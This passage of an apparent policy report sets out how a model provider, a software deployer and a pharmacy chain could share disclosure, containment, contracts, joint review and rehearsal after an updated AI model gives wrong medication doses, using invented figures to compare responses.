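Secrecy is the main difference between handling security flaws and handling harmful outputs. When a vendor keeps quiet about an unfixed security flaw, attackers are less likely to learn of it. But a model that recommends a wrong dose can harm patients without any attacker, and each day of silence exposes more of them. An embargo makes sense for a harmful output only if someone can provoke it on purpose, for example with wording that reliably makes a model explain how to build a weapon. The provider can then warn deployers about the weakness and withhold the wording.

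FIRST also suggests disclosing partial information early in some cases, and using temporary measures that may degrade a service until the full repair is ready. Both suit the pharmacy case, because the software company can tell other pharmacies to stop relying on dosing answers long before it can explain why the answers are wrong.

### Who informs whom

Each group should hear from the company that can reach it and that it has reason to trust. The following division is a suggestion, and each company still has its own legal reporting duties.

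| Audience | Who informs them | What the first message needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who may have a wrong dose | Pharmacy chain | What to do before the next dose, and a number to call |
| Other pharmacies that use the assistant | Software company | Which answers to check, from what time, and whether the assistant is off |
| Other deployers of the same model | Model provider | The version, the type of error and a test they can run |
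| Regulators | Each company that owes a report | Known facts, unknown facts and the names of the other companies involved |

The pharmacy chain should first telephone the patients at greatest risk, such as children and people taking insulin. It should call rather than email because some victims of the 2023 Microsoft intrusion mistook genuine email warnings for spam. The pharmacist needs to explain that the dose may be wrong and check what the patient has taken, and can do both without knowing the cause. If the chain cannot tell who received a wrong answer, it should contact everyone who asked about a dose while the faulty version was running.

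A software company that handles patient data on the chain's behalf normally cannot decide by itself to contact those patients. If the chain delays, the software company can still put a notice in the assistant, where anyone who returns to the conversation will see it. Patients who never reopen the assistant would miss the notice, so it only partly replaces the phone calls.

The provider should warn every deployer that uses the affected version, including those that have reported nothing. It does not need to name the software company or quote its patients. A message such as "this version may ignore a patient's weight when calculating a dose" gives another medical company something to test. If the provider waits to confirm the fault at each deployer, the smallest deployers will probably hear last.

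Regulators may receive separate reports on the same incident from all three companies. The companies should use the same times and identifiers in each report and state openly where they disagree. Otherwise, an official who sees three start dates will first have to work out whether the reports describe one incident or three.

### One joint statement or three separate ones

A joint statement gives the public one version of events and makes it harder for the companies to blame each other in the press. But it takes time, because managers and lawyers at three companies have to approve every sentence. They are likely to remove anything one of them dislikes, which may leave the statement too vague for a patient to use. Readers may also not be able to tell which company is responsible for which promise.

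Separate statements are quicker to issue and can be tailored to different audiences, but they can conflict, as Salesloft's and Google's did over the extent of the Drift theft. A company speaking alone can also more easily leave out whatever embarrasses it.

On the first day, the companies should issue separate statements based on one agreed fact sheet. The lead party keeps the sheet, which gives the incident's start time, the versions involved, the number of people known to be affected, the measures in force, the main unknowns and the time of the next update. It might read: "Three patients are known to have received a wrong dose. The companies are still checking other conversations. The software company suspended the assistant at 10:00." Each company can add what its own audience needs, but must tell the others before contradicting the sheet.

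Companies should not wait for agreement before issuing safety warnings. If another company has not answered within 30 minutes, the pharmacy chain should be free to publish what it knows from its own records. When a fact changes, the lead party should correct the sheet and every company should correct its statement the same day. This would avoid a delay like Microsoft's in correcting its account of its stolen signing key.

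A joint account of an incident makes more sense once the companies have finished investigating. Hugging Face published the post-mortem on its 2026 break-in, with contributions from OpenAI, after each company had made its own disclosure. The same order would suit the pharmacy case, and a joint account could record any remaining disagreement.

### Reviewing the response together

CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it, which is soon enough for people to remember why they acted as they did. It also recommends that the review include a timeline from detection to resolution and focus on weaknesses in the system instead of blame. But when three companies review an incident together, each has a financial interest in what they conclude about the cause.

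The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents in the US, has long relied on help from the companies that built and operated the aircraft, because few others understand it as well. Under its party system, the board invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and they can supply technical experts. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, takes part by right. Parties may not send lawyers or representatives of insurers or claimants.

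An NTSB investigator directs the work, and board staff lead specialist groups on matters such as engines or flight controls. The parties' experts join these groups to collect and test evidence, but may not release information without the board's approval. The board's own staff do the analysis. Parties may submit proposed findings in writing, but only the board's members vote on the probable cause.

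The 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh, which killed all 132 people on board, shows why it matters both that manufacturers supply vital evidence and that the board can reject their explanations. Two years into the investigation, a Boeing engineer studying test data noticed that a jammed valve could make a 737's rudder move the opposite way from the pilot's command. Boeing still argued that the pilots had more likely caused the crash by holding the rudder over. In 1999 the board concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed because of such a jam.

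Critics think the parties are too involved in the investigation. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND Corporation study that the board commissioned, warned that the parties are often likely to be sued over the accident, so they may try to steer investigators away from their own failures. They also learn about the evidence while victims' families are excluded from the investigation. The study recommended that the board make more use of independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

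Defenders reply that the board could not employ specialists in every aircraft and engine, and that parties with opposing interests check each other. A pilots' union, for example, has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. The board can also punish misconduct. In 2011 it removed American Airlines from an investigation because the airline's staff had downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing it over. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, because Boeing had discussed the case with reporters. But such penalties work only when the board discovers the breach. Defenders have therefore only partly answered the worry about evidence that a company never mentions, and the case for more independent experts remains strong.

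The three companies in the pharmacy case could copy much of this. They would choose an outside reviewer before any incident and give the reviewer a copy of the shared record soon after one occurs. Each company would supply an engineer or pharmacist to help establish the facts and could comment on a draft, but the reviewer would decide the cause and publish any objections beside the findings. The reviewer should also hear from patients or their representatives, to avoid one of the complaints about air-accident investigations.

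A private reviewer would lack the board's legal powers. The NTSB can compel companies to produce evidence, and federal law keeps its final reports, but not its investigators' factual reports, out of lawsuits for damages. The pharmacy reviewer could not force a company to open its records, and patients could probably use the findings in court. The companies would also be paying the reviewer, but they could reduce this conflict of interest by paying the whole fee in advance and giving up any right to end the review early.

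The work METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in is a partial precedent, but it concentrated on the cause of the incident. A review of the pharmacy incident should also cover the response. It would need to explain why the updated model misread the software company's instruction and why, for example, two hours passed between the first patient's complaint and the decision to disable dosing advice.

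## Putting the arrangement in contracts and rehearsing it

An outside reviewer can examine the pharmacy incident only if the companies agreed beforehand to open their records. The night-time phone number, the transfer of the lead and the shared log also depend on promises missing from model providers' standard terms. The three companies can put these promises in a short annex to their main contracts, then rehearse the arrangement to find out whether it works.

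### A draft annex

The table gives draft wording for the pharmacy case. It does not come from a published standard, the time limits are suggestions, and lawyers would have to adapt the wording to local law.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Contacts | Each company has a phone number that a person answers at all hours. That person can order the company's emergency actions, or can reach someone who can within 15 minutes. |
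| Severity | All three companies use the same four levels. The most severe level that any of them sets stands until all three agree to lower it. |
| Leadership | The deployer leads unless the agreed rule points to another company. The lead moves when a named person at the new company accepts it. If the leader does not respond within 15 minutes, the next company on the list takes over. |
| Acting alone | Without asking the others, the customer may stop using the product, the deployer may disable a feature or the whole application, and the provider may restore an earlier model or suspend a faulty one. The service restarts only when the deployer and the customer both agree. |
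| Notice | In a level 1 or 2 incident, the company that declares it phones the other two within 15 minutes and sends a written report within an hour. The report need not give a cause. Within four hours, the provider says whether it has seen the fault elsewhere. The provider also gives 14 days' notice of a planned model change and keeps the old version available for 60 days afterwards. |
| Logs | After the first call, each company stops deleting records of the affected conversations and confirms this in writing within two hours. It keeps them until the joint review ends, unless data protection law requires otherwise. |
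| Public statements | Any company may warn people at risk immediately, and may name the others if the warning needs it. It sends any other statement to the other two companies 30 minutes before publishing it. |
| Costs | Each company pays its own costs during the incident. After the joint review, the companies divide the cost of contacting patients and hiring experts according to the findings, up to an agreed limit. |
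| Good-faith containment | A company owes the others nothing for stopping a service if it honestly believed people were at risk, wrote down its reasons, chose the narrowest measure it could rely on and told the others promptly. This does not excuse gross negligence or limit patients' claims. |
| Rehearsal | The companies rehearse together twice a year, once without warning. |

The term on acting alone makes stopping easier than restarting, because a mistaken restart can injure someone. It also lets a provider suspend a model when the provider's own update is hurting people, which the standard terms do not clearly allow.

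The first written report does not have to give a cause, because nobody is likely to know it within an hour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis lead to premature, unreliable reports. Its warning is about reports to governments, but an engineer who had to name a cause before calling a pharmacy would face the same problem.

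The companies may find the good-faith term the hardest to negotiate. Suppose the software company disables dosing advice for a weekend because of a complaint that turns out to be mistaken. The pharmacy chain has paid for extra pharmacists and might want the money back. An engineer who expects such a claim may wait for more evidence while patients receive wrong doses. The chain could object that the term excuses carelessness, and requiring written reasons only partly addresses this. But the software company also loses business and goodwill when it stops its product, so it has little reason to act carelessly.

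The cost term lets the companies act before they agree on who pays, as US officials can when they draw on the federal fund for oil spills. Dividing the costs afterwards would conflict with the liability caps and indemnities in the providers' standard terms, so the annex must take precedence over those terms. With OpenAI, for example, it could do so as part of the order form.

### Flow-down clauses

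Because the pharmacy chain has no contract with the model provider, it could not enforce a promise by the provider to answer the software company's emergency calls within 15 minutes. If the chain called the provider itself, support staff would find no account in its name and might not know that it used their model.

A flow-down clause partly solves this by obliging a company to put the same duty in its contract with its own supplier. The chain could require the software company to answer calls at night and to obtain the same promise from its model provider. The duty flows "down" the line of suppliers, a direction engineers describe as upstream.

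The clause works only if the provider accepts the duty. Even then, the customer has to press the software company, which has to press the provider. The draft annex requires the company that declares an incident to phone the other two, so that one company's deadline isn't added to the next.

All three companies could sign one agreement instead, but a provider with thousands of deployers is unlikely to sign one with each deployer's customers. It would be more realistic to attach the same annex to both contracts and have the provider accept emergency calls from people at the chain whom the software company has named. The chain could then call the provider directly, but would have no right to sue if nobody answered. The provider would also have to agree to let its staff share confidential information on those calls.

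The US government has proposed using flow-down clauses to impose requirements on AI companies with which it has no contract. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause on protecting government data that large language models process. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, explain that the clause's requirements must pass through the whole supply chain. According to PubKGroup, the clause defines the roles of developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. A subcontractor in one of these roles takes on that role's duties.

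According to Holland & Knight (2026), the earlier March draft went further and made the main contractor directly responsible for whether its AI service providers complied. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a trade group, objected that unnecessarily burdensome terms drive suppliers out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. The objection has some force for small deployers, which cannot make a model provider sign anything, though suppliers also have an interest in lighter terms. Venable (2026) reports that under the June version, a contractor can meet its duty of care by relying on the flow-down terms or by obtaining a statement that the other company has carried out the requirements.

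The draft would be a poor model for the pharmacy annex in other respects. It protects data, allows 72 hours for notice of an incident and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, exempts language models embedded in common commercial products. It was also still a proposal, open for comment until August 3, 2026. But it suggests that the buyer's size matters a lot, because a government can at least try to set terms for companies two links away in the supply chain, which a pharmacy chain would struggle to do.

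### What a small deployer can obtain

A software company with six employees will probably have to accept its provider's standard terms. It can still put much of the annex into its contract with the pharmacy chain, including the phone numbers, the severity levels, the right to stop the assistant and the protection for doing so in good faith. It must not promise the chain anything that only the provider can deliver, such as a rollback within an hour.

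The software company can also take several precautions without the provider's consent. It can pin a model version where the provider offers this, keep its own logs and test a second provider's model as a replacement. It should give the provider an email address that staff monitor at weekends, because OpenAI's notices count as given when sent.

Standard terms will not give a deployer a named engineer at the provider, an answer within four hours, permission to pass on explanations or a contribution to costs. A large deployer may be able to negotiate these. Small ones would benefit most from an industry standard that every provider applied to every customer. The standard could set a common format for emergency reports, a minimum period for keeping old versions available, and a duty to warn everyone who uses a version with a known dangerous fault.

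The Frontier Model Forum's work does not yet meet this need. Its brief describes incident response as led mainly by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams. It lists lawyers, forensic and security consultants, and government agencies as outside helpers, but not the companies that build on the model. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has piloted this sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It plans to include other frontier AI companies, but that would still leave out the software company in the pharmacy case.

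Some measures would need legislation, such as a public penalty for providers that ignore emergency calls, or legal protection for companies that share evidence of harmful outputs. Once it applies, Article 25 of the EU AI Act will require model suppliers to help with high-risk systems. Legislators could also shield companies from patients' claims over good-faith efforts to contain an incident, but this would be harder to justify because patients would then bear the losses from mistakes they could not have prevented.

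### Rehearsing the pharmacy incident

The companies can test the annex by acting out the pharmacy incident. The numbers here are invented. The assistant handles 12,000 conversations a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. After a model update, 0.5% of them contain a wrong dose, or 60 a day and 2.5 an hour. The table compares the response with and without an agreement.

| Hours after the update | Without an agreement | Wrong answers so far | With an agreement | Wrong answers so far |
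|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A pharmacist notices a wrong dose and tells head office | 15 | A pharmacist notices a wrong dose and calls the deployer's emergency number | 15 |
| 8 | Head office is collecting more examples | 20 | The deployer disables dosing questions | 20 |
| 12 | The deployer hears of the fault and asks the provider to investigate | 30 | Pharmacists are answering dosing questions | 20 |
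| 36 | The provider restores the old model | 90 | The provider restores the old model, and the companies test it before restarting | 20 |

The agreement prevents 70 wrong answers. If the deployer had heard at hour 12 and disabled dosing questions immediately, the total would have been 30, so acting without waiting for the provider prevents 60 wrong answers and the faster report prevents another 10. The software company and the pharmacy chain could do all of this by themselves, which is encouraging for small deployers, but they would still need the provider to repair the model and warn other companies.

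An earlier stop also makes it easier to find the patients. In the replay test, 7% of dosing questions got a wrong answer, so 60 wrong answers a day implies about 860 dosing questions a day, or 36 an hour. Staff would have to check about 290 conversations after an eight-hour fault and about 1,300 after a 36-hour one.

The agreement would not have prevented the 15 wrong answers given before anyone noticed. If the pharmacist noticed at hour 30 and the deployer acted two hours later, there would be 80 wrong answers, 75 of them given before the first call. Routine checks would then help more than the agreement. A pharmacist who read 50 randomly chosen dosing answers soon after an update would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one error.

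To rehearse this, a facilitator gives each company only the information it would have in a real incident. A pharmacist receives an invented complaint, the software company has its logs, and the provider has a dashboard that shows nothing unusual. Staff make real phone calls but disable dosing questions only on a test copy of the assistant. The facilitator records the time of each call and decision, and can add complications, such as an engineer who doesn't answer the phone.

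### What a false alarm costs

Some rehearsals should contain no fault, because staff who expect one every time will learn to stop the assistant without checking. Suppose the pharmacist misread the patient's record and the assistant's dose was correct. The deployer still disables dosing questions at hour 8, finds nothing wrong and restores them at hour 20.

Over those 12 hours, pharmacists handle about 430 dosing questions, which take about 21 hours of work at three minutes each. If the deployer had switched off the whole assistant, pharmacists would have had to handle 6,000 conversations, or 300 hours of work at the same rate.

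Patients may also be harmed if they cannot get an answer. Suppose 1% of those with a dosing question give up waiting and take a wrong dose. The false alarm would then cause about four wrong doses. In the real incident, dosing questions would be off for 28 hours, from hour 8 to hour 36, which would cause about ten wrong doses. The early stop would still prevent a net 60, and about 14 false alarms would cancel that benefit.

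Stopping the assistant can cause more wrong doses than it prevents if the replacement is poor. If the deployer switched off everything and the queue for the pharmacists' phone line grew so long that 10% of patients with dosing questions took a wrong dose, the stop would cause about 100 wrong doses during the real incident and prevent 70. The companies should rehearse the phone line as well as the off switch.

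### Whether exercises improve responses

Some of the most direct evidence comes from hospitals' response to the Manchester Arena bombing. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. Two months before the bombing, the city's health services had held two exercises. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, participants talked through what they would do. Exercise Socrates simulated an attack on Manchester airport in real time, and staff had to distribute and treat 187 imaginary casualties.

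Of the 28 respondents who took part in the Socrates exercise, 24 (86%) thought it had made a difference to their response. Five of the 13 who took part in the Elsa exercise (38%) thought the same of it. The comparison is rough because eight people attended both, but it suggests that practising a task, as in Socrates, helps more than discussing it, as in Elsa.

Both exercises used a draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. Health services followed the plan on the night of the bombing, although it was still unfinished. One responder recalled that ambulance controllers did not have to phone hospitals to ask whether they had room. Permission to disable dosing questions without calling the provider would save time in the same way.

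The 36 respondents who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But the two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance and to their organisation's command and coordination, and about 90% of each group were clear about their main role. Skryabina et al. suggest that experienced colleagues may explain the similarity. Some people who had not attended also relied on those who had, which could hide a benefit of the exercises.

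The study calls its findings strong objective evidence, which overstates what a small survey of people rating themselves can show. It gives plausible examples of how exercises help. During an exercise, staff found a problem with supplying blood and fixed it before the bombing, whereas Greater Manchester Police had not acted on lessons from its own earlier exercises. One responder doubted that the training would have worked as well six months later.

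Research on tabletop exercises has similar limits. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercise, and ten measured what they learned. Only two measured how people behaved afterwards, and three measured results for organisations or patients. Another review, *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, linked drills to greater confidence and found short, frequent sessions promising.

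Confidence is a weak measure, since a team can feel ready and still be slow. AI companies can easily measure speed too, by running a drill on a copy of the product and timing each step. CoSAI's incident response framework recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, and technical drills that test containment and measure response times. For the most autonomous agents, it recommends testing the off switch every month or after each new deployment. The evidence from Manchester supports frequent practice, though it cannot show that quarterly is the right interval.

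### AI exercises so far

The closest public precedents for a joint exercise are two that CISA held before publishing its AI playbook in January 2025. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first, held at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. CISA did not disclose the scenario. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second, which tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. A CISA press release lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the participants. Suppliers and users of AI therefore practised together, but the exercises covered only security incidents, and CISA has not published how quickly the participants acted.

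Public reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern plans or exercises inside one company. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe focused mainly on educating members of Congress, which would not help a deployer reach an engineer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

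Financial authorities are planning wider exercises. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported in October that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance but had not announced a date. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents.

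These plans concentrate on cyberattacks and disrupted services. None of the public reports describes a completed exercise in which a model provider, a deployer and a customer practised responding to a faulty model. Companies rarely publicise their exercises, so some may have held one privately.

### A readiness checklist

Someone judging an arrangement can ask the companies to perform these tests. The time limits are suggestions for a product that could injure people.

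- Call each company's emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A person should answer, and the provider's should be able to order a rollback or reach someone who can within 15 minutes.
- Ask the deployer's on-call engineer to disable one feature on a test copy. The engineer should finish within 30 minutes without asking a manager.
- Have the customer's night manager switch off the product at one site. Users there should immediately see a phone number, and someone should answer it.
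- Send a test warning to each company's formal notice address on a Friday evening. Someone should acknowledge it within an hour.
- Pick a conversation from three weeks ago. Each company should find the records it is supposed to hold within an hour, using the common identifier.
- Ask the deployer to run 20 saved questions on the previous model version. It should have the answers the same day.
- Ask the three companies separately who would lead if one application failed, and who would lead if several did. Their answers should match.
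- Choose a problem that the last rehearsal exposed. The company responsible should be able to demonstrate the repair.
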